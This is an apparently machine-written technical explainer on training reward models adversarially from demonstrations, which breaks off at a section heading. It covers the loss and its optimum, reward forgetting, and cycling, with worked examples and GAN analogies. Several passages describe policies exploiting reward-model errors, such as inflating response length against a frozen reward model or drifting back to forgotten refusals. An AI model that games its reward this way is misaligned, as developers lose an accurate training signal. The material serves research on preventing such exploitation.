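# Replaying past policy outputs when training a reward model from demonstrations: forgetting, cycling and historical negatives

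## How a reward model is trained against its own policy

A language model generates its output partly at random, so the same prompt can yield many outputs, each with its own probability. Reinforcement learning is one way to change those probabilities. A training program samples outputs from the model, a scorer gives each a number, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained this way the *policy*. If the scorer is a trained neural network, it is called a *reward model*.

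In mathematics or programming, the scores can come from a checker that compares an answer with a known result or runs a set of tests. For open-ended writing, developers often pay people to say which of two outputs they prefer, and fit the reward model to those labels. A third source is *demonstrations*, which are outputs that an expert produced for particular prompts. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses grant proposals as one of its cases. Abstracts from grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health are available, but no program can reliably grade a new one.

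Demonstrations come without scores or bad examples, so developers use the policy's own outputs as the bad examples, or *negatives*. They train the reward model to tell demonstrations from negatives, then train the policy to raise the reward model's score. Crude differences such as length or formatting disappear first, because the policy can fix them easily. Further training then pushes the reward model towards the subtler differences that remain. Bou and colleagues trained on reference answers alone and matched reinforcement learning with an exact checker on multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task, provided that the reward model was large enough and training ran long enough.

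### One pass through the loop

Bou and colleagues use about the plainest version of the loop in current work. It has three steps.

1. **Sample.** The program draws a batch of prompts with their demonstrations and samples several outputs per prompt from the current policy. The policy writes out its reasoning before it answers, but only the answer goes to the reward model. The demonstrations contain no reasoning, so a visible trace would give away the source at once.
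2. **Update the reward model.** The program labels each demonstration "reference" and each policy output "generated", and takes a gradient step that improves the reward model's predictions of those labels. Here the reward model is a second language model that emits a single token, A or B. Its probability for A is the score.
3. **Update the policy.** The score becomes the reward. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of all outputs for the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation, so an output gains probability only if it beat its siblings. A *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving its output distribution away from a reference model, here the policy as it stood before training. The penalty limits how far the policy can go in chasing the reward model's mistakes.

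The loop then starts again with outputs from the changed policy. In the basic setup the previous batch plays no further part.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) and *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) use variants of the same loop, called RARO and VARL respectively.

### The loss, its optimum and the reward

Write $p_E(y \mid x)$ for the probability that an expert answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the policy's probability of the same output. The reward model's output $D(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, estimates the chance that $y$ is a demonstration. Step 2 minimises the binary cross-entropy

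$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,y)\big)\big].$$

The first term grows when a demonstration gets a low score, the second when a policy output gets a high one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, found the best possible $D$ by treating each output separately. A single $y$ contributes $-p_E \log D - \pi \log(1-D)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_E/D = \pi/(1-D)$, and so

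$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{p_E(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The odds $D^*/(1-D^*)$ are then just $p_E/\pi$, and their logarithm is a natural reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{D^*(x,y)}{1-D^*(x,y)} = \log\frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) uses this form. Maximising its average is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the experts.

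Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a short one and a padded one. Experts give the short answer 80% of the time, and the policy gives it 40%.

| Output | $p_E$ | $\pi$ | $D^*$ | $\log(p_E/\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Padded | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | −1.10 |

The short answer earns more, so the next policy update makes it more common. But the reward depends on a ratio with the policy's probability in the denominator, so an answer's reward falls as the policy produces it more often. If one update runs too long and the policy reaches 96% short and 4% padded answers, the optimal reward for the short answer drops to −0.18, and the padded answer, which was penalised before the update, now earns 1.61. These rewards are correct, because experts pad one answer in five and the policy now rarely does. A high reward therefore means that experts produce an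 output more often than the policy currently does, not that the output is good. When the two distributions agree, $D^*$ is ½ everywhere and the reward is zero for every output.

Implementations differ in which function of $D$ they use as the policy's reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses $\log D$, while Bou and colleagues use $D$ itself, as do Damani and colleagues, who multiply it by the output of a correctness checker. They argue for plain $D$ because it stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-odds can become extreme and make the policy's gradient estimates noisy. All three functions increase with $D$, so they rank the answers to a prompt identically and differ only in the size of the gaps between rewards.

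The formula for $D^*$ assumes equal weight on the two sources, unlimited samples and a reward model that can represent any function. Real reward models can't represent every function, sometimes by design. Wiliński and colleagues reduce each response to eight numbers, including its length, a helpfulness score and its mix of topics, and fit a logistic classifier to those numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. They show that this classifier can do no better than chance exactly when the averages of all these quantities agree between experts and policy, so it can't detect differences that leave those averages unchanged.

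There is also a *pairwise form* of the loss, which compares a demonstration $y_E$ with a policy output $y_-$ for the same prompt. The reward model gives each a free score $s$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_E) - s(x,y_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. With a flexible enough model the best score again orders outputs by $\log p_E - \log \pi$, as Wiliński and colleagues note, so the target is the same as before. What changes is the difficulty of the task. Cai and colleagues found that judging answers one at a time became unstable as the policy approached the experts, because the reward model had nothing to compare an answer with and sank towards guessing. Their version shows it both answers and lets it declare a tie.

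### Where the loop comes from

The loop adapts the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for producing images. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training alternates between one or more steps on the discriminator (one in the original experiments) and one step on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if the discriminator reaches its optimum each time and the generator moves in small enough steps, the generator's distribution converges to that of the data. The proof assumes that both networks can represent any function. For a language model, the policy replaces the generator, the reward model replaces the discriminator, and the demonstrations replace the training images. An image generator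 can receive gradients directly through the discriminator because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Words are discrete, so the policy learns from a single number per output instead, which requires reinforcement learning.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), or GAIL, had already made that change for simulated robots. It trained a discriminator on state-action pairs from both an expert's trajectories and the learner's. Each iteration samples fresh trajectories from the current policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes a reinforcement-learning step limited in size by a KL constraint. (Their labels are reversed, so a high $D$ marks the learner and the policy tries to lower it.) On nine control tasks, GAIL usually beat direct copying of the expert's actions. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it reached full expert performance at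 every dataset size they tried, while copying never passed 60%. The method translates directly to text if the state is the prompt plus the words so far and the action is the next word, or, more simply, if the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Ho and Ermon's KL constraint keeps each policy close to the previous one, whereas the usual KL penalty for language models keeps the policy close to a fixed reference throughout training.

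### Why the negatives come from the latest policy

The original GAN and GAIL algorithms and the basic setup of Bou and colleagues use *latest-only negatives*, meaning that the reward model trains only against the policy's current outputs. This is partly because the program already has to sample those outputs for the policy update. Cai and colleagues also set out a derivation for this choice, although their final method mixes in older outputs.

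Take any reward $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$. If the policy maximises that reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z_\phi(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-answer example, with the current policy as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies 0.4 by 2 and 0.6 by ⅓ and lands exactly on the experts' 0.8 and 0.2. Halving $\beta$ produces the overshoot to 0.96 and 0.04.

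Now choose $\phi$ so that this best policy gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r_\phi/\beta - \log Z_\phi$. The first term does not depend on $\phi$. The derivative of the last works out to an average over the best policy's own outputs, which leaves

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

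The goal is to raise the reward of demonstrations and lower the reward of samples from the policy that is optimal *for the current reward*. Finding that policy would take a full run of reinforcement learning after every change to $\phi$, so Cai and colleagues substitute the current policy, which training has been pushing towards it. An earlier *checkpoint* (a saved version of the policy) was trained to maximize an earlier reward and is usually a worse substitute.

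This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because the current policy is also an approximation and may still be far from the optimum after only a few update steps. Old samples also don't have to bias the estimate. Finn and colleagues mention in a footnote that robotics researchers typically keep old samples because collecting new ones requires running a physical machine. They correct for the samples' origin by computing the sampling density over all the past generators together.

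If the negatives go stale, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Wiliński and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point, once with a reward model frozen after its first fit and once with regular refitting. The frozen reward model had learned to treat length as a sign of expertise, and the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, against 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the frozen reward model scored a random demonstration above a random policy output only about 8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With refitting, the average response stayed near 648 tokens and the reward model scored the demonstration higher about 54% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons with the original model, the refitted run won 85.8% of decided cases and the frozen run 58.1%. When they removed length from the features, the two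 schedules did about equally well, so the benefit of refitting came specifically from keeping the policy from exploiting length.

That experiment shows that the negatives should include current outputs, but not that they should include only those. The refitted reward model was trained with half the weight on the initial data and half on a buffer of recent responses, so it never used only the latest outputs as negatives.

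### Online and round-based training

How quickly negatives go out of date depends on the schedule. In *online adversarial training*, the policy and the reward model take turns every few steps or update together. Bou and colleagues ran one of their tasks for at least 4,000 steps and added a gate that skips reward-model updates while the reward model's accuracy is too high. They capped consecutive skips so that the reward model never goes long without training on the current policy's outputs. Successive batches of negatives differ only slightly, but after thousands of steps the reward model has long since stopped training on the early ones.

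*Round-based training* collects a large batch of outputs, trains a model on it at length, and repeats the process a few times. For example, one baseline in Cai and colleagues' experiments uses three rounds of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each round samples one response per question and pairs it with the expert's answer as the preferred one. The negatives become outdated as the policy changes within a round, then change abruptly at the next, when the developer must choose whether to discard the previous set or add to it.

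Under either schedule, using only the latest outputs as negatives leaves the scores of some answers unconstrained. In the worked example, a third answer might be a refusal that the policy gave often in early training but now almost never gives, and that no expert ever wrote. Both $p_E$ and $\pi$ are close to zero there, so $D^*$ approaches 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues remark in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined at such points. A neural network still assigns the refusal some score, and once refusals vanish from the batches, the loss no longer keeps that score low. If the score drifts upward, reinforcement learning could bring the refusals back. Developers could guard against this by keeping *historical negatives*, outputs from earlier versions of the policy, in the reward model's training data. It is not clear when that protection is worth having, given that the reward's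 derivation calls for current outputs.

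## Reward forgetting: when the reward model stops recognising old failures

*Reward forgetting* occurs when a reward model can no longer score an old policy's outputs below demonstrations, though it once could. For example, the score of refusals that the policy stopped producing long ago may drift upward. Training curves do not show this because they only track scores for current outputs, so a developer has to save old outputs and score them again to detect it.

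### Measuring it

At policy checkpoint $k$, the developer samples outputs from $\pi_k$ on held-out prompts and stores them. At each later time $t$, the reward model of that moment scores the stored outputs and the demonstrations for the same prompts. If $s_t(x,y)$ is its score, expressed as log-odds, the margin for checkpoint $k$ is

$$M_k(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}\big[s_t(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[s_t(x,y)\big],$$

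and forgetting is the drop from the best margin so far:

$$F_k(t) = \max_{k \le u \le t} M_k(u) - M_k(t).$$

A reward model can double all its scores without changing their order, so it also helps to report how often a demonstration outscores an old output, where 50% is chance. For the policy, how old failures score against its current outputs matters more, because GRPO compares outputs only with others sampled for the same prompt. Training can push the policy back toward an old failure as soon as that failure outscores its current outputs, even if demonstrations still score higher.

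The measure can also indicate forgetting when none has occurred. In the two-answer example, the optimal reward gives the original policy a margin of 0.72. After the overshoot to 96% short answers, that margin drops to −0.72. $F$ is then 1.43, although the reward model is exactly right at both moments. A drop is evidence of forgetting only if experts almost never produce the stored outputs, so the test set should consist of clear failures such as refusals.

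### Problems that look similar

A reward model has forgotten only if it once did better, and often it never did. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the usual preference-based pipeline, in which the reward model trains once, on labelled samples from the starting policy. As the policy changed, its outputs stopped resembling those samples and the reward model became inaccurate. This is not forgetting, because the margin on the new outputs was never higher.

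One common check is to freeze a finished reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch, so that the new policy passes through early, clumsy behaviour again. If the new policy does badly, the check can't show whether the reward model forgot that behaviour or had too few examples of it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this check on a simulated running robot with rewards learned from preferences. Increasing the original policy's practice during reward learning from 1 million to 8 million steps made that policy better but made new policies trained on the finished reward worse. This looks like forgetting, but the method kept all its old comparisons in the training set. They instead suspect that the longer practice filled the dataset with good behaviour and left too few examples of the stages before it. New policies don't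 always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that corrected rewards trained new policies to near-optimal performance in three simulated control tasks, though in one of them performance deteriorated when training ran much longer.

A frozen reward model can't forget, because its weights never change and $F_k(t)$ is zero for every checkpoint. The runaway response lengths that Wiliński and colleagues observed with a frozen reward came instead from weights that already rewarded length before policy training began, with coefficients of 2.57 for adult readers and 3.75 for children.

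The policy can forget as well. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how models that process images and text lost earlier skills when reinforcement learning trained them on a series of reasoning tasks. A KL constraint did not fix this and made new tasks harder to learn. Policy forgetting can even offset reward forgetting, since a policy that has lost the ability to produce an old failure can't easily return to it when the reward model stops rejecting it.

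### Why nothing holds the old scores in place

The optimal reward model compares $p_E$ with $\pi$, and for an abandoned failure both are close to zero. To see what this does to training, suppose the reward model were a lookup table with a separate log-odds score $s(y)$ for each output. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for one entry is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(y)} = -\,p_E(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - D(x,y)\big) + \pi(y \mid x)\,D(x,y).$$

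If both probabilities are zero, the gradient is also zero, whatever the score. The loss is the same whether refusals score −3 or +3. But the table would keep the −3, because no update would change that entry.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model with the standard softmax output gives every possible completion some positive probability. But training uses only the outputs that are sampled. Damani and colleagues draw 1,024 outputs per step, so a type of output with a probability of one in a billion would turn up about once in a million steps.

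Real reward models lack the lookup table's protection, and the old score can drift in several ways:

- **Shared parameters.** A neural network computes all its scores from the same weights, so an update that lowers the score of one output also moves others.
- **Weight decay.** Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step. In a lookup table, shrinkage of 0.01% per step would turn a score of −3 into about −1.1 after 10,000 steps.
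- **Retraining from scratch.** If the developer fits a new reward model each round, the old score is gone immediately. The new one depends on how the model generalises from the current batches.

Limited capacity can also cause forgetting. If a reward model can't fit old and new outputs at the same time, using only the latest outputs as negatives pushes it to fit the new ones.

An unconstrained score is harmless if something else blocks the output. Damani and colleagues deliberately train their reward model only on policy outputs that pass the correctness checker. The scores of failing outputs can therefore drift, but the checker multiplies them by zero before they reach the policy. Methods without a checker lack this safeguard.

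### A reward with two features

A linear reward with two features shows how quickly a reward model with shared weights can forget what it learned earlier. The features are an answer's length relative to the experts' average and whether the answer contains concrete detail.

| Answer | Length | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | −2 | 0 |
| Padded answer | 2 | 0 |

The score is $s = w_1 \cdot \text{length} + w_2 \cdot \text{detail}$, and both weights start at zero. Training uses the pairwise loss with a learning rate of 1. Each update subtracts the negative's features from the demonstration's, multiplies the difference by $1 - \sigma(m)$, and adds the result to the weights. Here $m$ is the current margin, which is the demonstration's score minus the negative's.

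At first the policy only refuses. The margin is 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. The difference between demonstration and refusal is (2, 1), so the weights become (1, 0.5). The reward model now scores refusals far below demonstrations, but it also rewards length. Padded answers score highest, so the policy switches to padding.

The second update uses only padded answers as negatives. The difference is (−2, 1) and the margin is −1.5, which gives a multiplier of 0.82. The weights become (−0.64, 1.32).

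| | Demonstration | Refusal | Padded answer | Refusal margin | Padded margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | −1.50 |
| After update 2 | 1.32 | 1.27 | −1.27 | 0.05 | 2.59 |

The refusal margin has dropped from 2.50 to 0.05, so $F$ is 2.45 after a single update that involved no refusals. A policy that pads every answer would now gain 2.54 by refusing, almost as much as the 2.59 it would gain by answering like an expert. A third update against padded answers would put refusals 0.16 above the demonstration.

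Capacity was not the problem. Weights of (0, 1) reject both failures, because both lack detail. But the second update had no reason to respect the first, and the quickest way to penalise padding was to reverse the weight on length. In general, if $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ are the feature differences between the demonstration and the two failures, an update against the new failure changes the old margin by

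$$\eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(m_{\text{new}})\big)\;\Delta_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{new}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Here the dot product is −4 from length plus 1 from detail. Forgetting occurs when it is negative, meaning that the two failures differ from the demonstration in opposing ways. When it is positive, training against the new failure strengthens the rejection of the old one.

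### When the policy matches the experts

A discriminator can also forget when the generator succeeds in matching the real data, because $D^*$ is then ½ everywhere. Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018) point out in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* that a discriminator can reach this optimum without using any features, so the loss does not preserve what it has learned. They add that regularisation might leave the discriminator with only the minor features that still separate real from generated images.

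A reward model in this state gives refusals the same reward as everything else, so it stops pushing the policy away from them but does not pull it back towards them. How much this matters depends on what else influences the policy. A KL penalty towards a starting model that often refused would slightly favour refusals, with nothing to oppose it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another risk, because it magnifies small errors when all rewards are nearly equal.

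A shrinking margin is therefore ambiguous near the end of a successful run. The reward model has become uninformative if it scores old failures the same as everything else, and misleading, which is worse, if it scores them above current outputs.

### Diagnoses in adversarial networks

Three groups working on image GANs described discriminator forgetting in 2018. Liang, Li and colleagues tested it most directly in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018). They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and, at regular intervals, drew 70,000 images from the generator. They then reinitialised the discriminator and trained it to convergence on each set in turn, without mixing in earlier ones. After each stage they measured the share of images from earlier sets that it still labelled as fake. That share dropped steeply as soon as training moved on to the next set.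 A method that protects important weights reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that GANs don't normally train this way. A discriminator usually takes only a few steps before the generator changes again, whereas here it trained for as long as it took to overwrite what it had learned. The setup is closer to round-based training than to online training. Their measure also uses only fake images. A discriminator that had started scoring all images as more real would produce the same drop, even if it still ranked real digits above old fakes.

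Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, studied forgetting during ordinary GAN training. In a toy problem with eight clusters of points on a circle, the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified the fakes from iteration 3,000 as real. On handwritten digits, they saved a set of fake images and tracked the discriminator's scores for them from iteration 10,000 to 200,000. This is close to the measure defined above but leaves out the demonstrations. A standard GAN's scores for the same image looked random over time. With a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, the scores stayed below 0.5 throughout.

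They also tested what the discriminator had learned about real digits by moving real images step by step in a random direction until they were mostly noise, and plotting the scores along the way. A good discriminator should give the original image the highest score. At iteration 100,000 the score fell steadily along the line for every image they plotted, and at iteration 200,000 it rose steadily, so in both cases noisy images on one side outscored the real one. They saw this in all ten runs. This fits the two-feature example, because the discriminator had learned which side the current fakes were on rather than what a digit looks like.

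Thanh-Tung and Tran name two causes of forgetting. Updates use no information from earlier fakes, and what separates the current fakes from real data may be useless or harmful for separating the old ones, which corresponds to a zero or negative dot product. The severity depended on the setup. The digit experiments used simple fully connected networks, and forgetting was most severe with plain gradient descent. In the toy problem, an optimiser with momentum, which is standard for language models, gave much more stable results. A convolutional discriminator forgot less on photographs of faces, but on CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small images, it could not tell real images from noisy ones.

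In a simpler demonstration without a generator, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 to distinguish one of the ten classes from the rest, switching to a different class every 1,000 iterations. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018), a shorter version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell almost to 50% at each switch. When the sequence restarted after 10,000 iterations, the classifier did no better than it had the first time.

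This toy sequence exaggerates the problem for reward models. A picture of an aeroplane counts as positive when aeroplanes are the target and as negative for the next nine tasks, so later training contradicts earlier training. In reward model training, an old refusal never becomes a positive example. The same paper has more relevant evidence from a real GAN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every 100,000 iterations, Chen and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify the content of an image from the discriminator's internal features. Accuracy rose for the first 500,000 iterations and then declined. The decline shows that the discriminator lost useful features, but not that it scored old fakes higher as a result.

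### Do large pretrained reward models forget?

These discriminators were small by current standards and started from random weights. A reward model for language usually starts as a pretrained language model that can already recognise a refusal, so it may have little to forget. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that used later versions of a language reward model to score old checkpoints' outputs. The closest precedent for text is a test on past checkpoints in ColdGANs, an adversarial text generator from 2020. Damani and colleagues call discriminator forgetting a common failure mode and store old outputs to reduce it, but their ablations do not test whether storing them helps.

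The objection has some merit. A large model has many more features, so two unrelated failures are less likely to require opposite changes to the same weight. Demonstrations also have a lot in common, and a reward model that learns what experts do, rather than what the current policy gets wrong, will keep rejecting old failures even when they are no longer in its training data. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) offers indirect support. It reports that large pretrained models for controlling robots forgot little when trained on a series of tasks with reinforcement learning, and attributes this partly to their size. But size was one of three factors, and removing any one of them brought the forgetting back.

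That result also concerns policies trained by reinforcement learning, while a reward model learns by supervised classification. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two kinds of training in Llama and Qwen language models and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same or better performance on the new task. They attributed this to the model learning from its own current outputs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives a similar explanation: in reinforcement learning a model keeps sampling old behaviour that is still useful, whereas in supervised training old examples disappear unless the developer replays them. A reward model with latest-only negatives resembles the supervised case, because it doesn't generate the answers it learns from, and old failures leave its data when the policy abandons them.

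Pretraining doesn't rule out forgetting either. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a language model trained on other objectives lost its ability to follow certain prompted instructions that it still needed to follow. This happened in every run, and its score eventually fell to zero. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse. However, the model lost a general skill rather than the ability to reject particular outputs. *FLoRA* (2025) is more relevant here because the model that forgot was a reward model. It had learned to reward a robot for closing a drawer. When fine-tuned on a small set of preferences about style, it overfitted and gave high rewards only in a narrow region, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

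The main weakness of the objection is that a reward model can recognise a refusal without scoring it low. In the two-feature example, the features were perfect and never changed, but the reward model still forgot because the weights that turn features into a score changed. Pretraining gives a large reward model its features, but adversarial training still determines how it scores them. Such a model will probably keep rejecting crude failures that have distinctive features of their own. It is more likely to forget subtle failures that differ from expert answers in the opposite direction to later failures. For example, after training against answers that hedge too much, it may stop penalising answers that hedge too little.

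The experiment that would settle this needs little compute. With 20 saved versions of the policy and reward model and 200 stored outputs from each policy, scoring every old output with every later reward model takes about 46,000 evaluations, including those of the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues sample about that many outputs in 45 training steps.

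## Cycling: when the policy returns to outputs it had abandoned

A policy *cycles* when it returns to a kind of output it abandoned after the reward model learned to penalise it. Suppose refusals make up half of a policy's answers at step 500, almost none at step 2,000 and half again at step 4,000. This single return could be chance. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, a study of populations of game-playing programs that evolve against each other, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) say a system is cycling only if it repeatedly enters the same or similar states in the same or similar order, though not necessarily at regular intervals. Random drift also revisits old states, but in no particular order.

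An oscillating reward curve doesn't establish that the policy is returning to outputs it had abandoned. The policy's average reward rises when the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model and falls when training corrects that weakness, but the weakness could be a new one every time. The curve can also stay flat during a cycle if the reward model adapts as fast as the policy does. Similarly, Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that when evolving robots score steadily against current opponents, both sides could be stagnating or both could be improving. The evidence of cycling in language models is therefore indirect, since Cai and colleagues inferred it from a reward curve that oscillated when they removed the replay buffer.

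Recurrence is easier to see in small problems. Liang and colleagues trained a GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator collapsed onto one cluster, the discriminator pushed it away, and the generator moved clockwise from cluster to cluster until it returned to the first. Thanh-Tung and Tran saw the same rotation. Both groups attribute this to forgetting, although Liang and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture.

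### A cycle caused by forgetting

Suppose a policy can't yet match the expert and can only produce one of two failures, A or B. In each round, training the reward model sets the penalty for the policy's current failure to 1. The penalty for the other failure halves, because nothing in the training data maintains it. The policy then moves to whichever failure has the lower penalty.

| Round | Policy produces | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Next choice |
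|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | B |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| 4 | B | 0.5 | 1 | A |

The policy alternates forever, whatever the rate of decay. Even a penalty that lost 1% per round would eventually drop below 1, and a policy that always chooses the output with the lower penalty would then switch.

If penalties don't decay, both reach 1 in round 2 and stay there, so returning to A would not increase the policy's reward. Replaying old negatives has the same effect, because a batch that contains both failures renews both penalties.

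The policy is still failing at that point, and the benefit comes when it finds a better answer. Suppose a third answer, C, is flawed but closer to the expert's, so that its penalty never exceeds 0.7. With halving, the policy tries A, then B, then C, which leaves their penalties at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7. It then drops C, its best answer, for A, its oldest failure, and the sequence repeats. Without decay, the penalties are 1, 1 and 0.7, so the policy stays with C.

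A slow decay is harder to detect. At 1% per round, the policy would produce C for about 35 rounds before the penalty for A dropped below 0.7. A developer who stopped after 30 rounds would conclude that training had converged.

### Cycling without forgetting

The reward model in that example could have penalised both failures at once. Now suppose it can penalise only one at a time. It does best by penalising the failure that the policy is producing, while the policy does best by producing the other one. This is the game of *matching pennies*, in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ.

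When the policy and the reward model each respond as well as possible to the other's latest move, the policy produces A, so the reward model penalises A. The policy then switches to B, the reward model penalises B, and the policy returns to A. This cycle doesn't require either player to forget anything, because each responds only to the latest move. The only stable outcome, or *Nash equilibrium*, is for both to choose between A and B at random with equal probability, since neither can then gain by changing. The classic remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves.

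But using the whole history does not always stop the cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who add up what each option would have earned since the start of the game, giving every past moment equal weight. Each player then chooses the mixture of options that maximises this total minus a regularisation term, which keeps the choice from becoming too extreme. The paper proves that in a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

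Matching pennies shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy produces A and $q$ the probability that the reward model penalises A. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, one standard choice of regularisation gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2\,p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 2\,q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

The product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ then stays constant, because growth in one factor exactly cancels shrinkage in the other. The product reaches its maximum, 1/16, at the equilibrium $p = q = \tfrac12$. A run that starts anywhere else has a lower product, so it circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it. The averages of $p$ and $q$ over the whole run still approach ½.

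The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and a zero-sum game, and with a KL penalty on the policy the game is no longer zero-sum. The result also depends on the equilibrium being a mixture. If the only equilibrium has each player using a single option, the same learning rule converges to it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that language models will cycle, but it does show that a perfect memory isn't always enough to prevent cycling.

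### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) finds a similar rotation in about the smallest possible GAN, called the *Dirac-GAN*. All the real data are at 0, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin.

In terms of text, $\theta$ could be the length of the policy's answers relative to the experts' average. The reward model then has a single weight $w$ and gives an answer of relative length $x$ the score $wx$. (Mescheder and colleagues give high scores to fakes, so their signs are reversed.) A demonstration always scores 0, and its term in the cross-entropy loss is constant. What remains is $-\log(1-\sigma(w\theta))$. The reward model tries to lower this and the policy tries to raise it. With very small steps,

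$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sigma(w\theta)\,w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\sigma(w\theta)\,\theta.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2\theta$ and the second by $2w$ and adding them gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\theta^2 + w^2\big) = 0.$$

The pair $(\theta, w)$ therefore moves around a circle and never gets closer to the equilibrium at (0, 0).

Suppose the answers start out too long, with $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0$. The reward model learns to penalise length, so $w$ becomes negative and the answers shrink. When they reach the right length, $w$ is at its minimum of −1, so the policy keeps shortening them. Once the answers are too short, $w$ starts to rise, but it only gets back to 0 when $\theta$ is −1. The answers then grow past the right length and become too long again.

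Real training takes finite steps, and if both players update at the same time, every step increases the distance from the equilibrium, whatever the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.125% per step near the equilibrium and doubles in roughly 555 steps. Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles when the players took turns updating. Convergence also depends on the reward. If the policy maximises $\log D$, as in Wiliński and colleagues' method, training with very small steps converges, but extremely slowly.

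A KL penalty may stop the rotation. A stand-in for the penalty is a pull of $-\kappa(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ added to the policy's equation, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the relative length of the reference model's answers. The policy's resting point is still $\theta = 0$, because a constant nonzero $w$ offsets the pull. Small oscillations around that point die out if $\kappa\,\theta_{\text{ref}}^2 < 1$. This is one reason to expect less cycling in language models than in early GANs, which usually had no such pull.

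### What an old negative does in the Dirac-GAN

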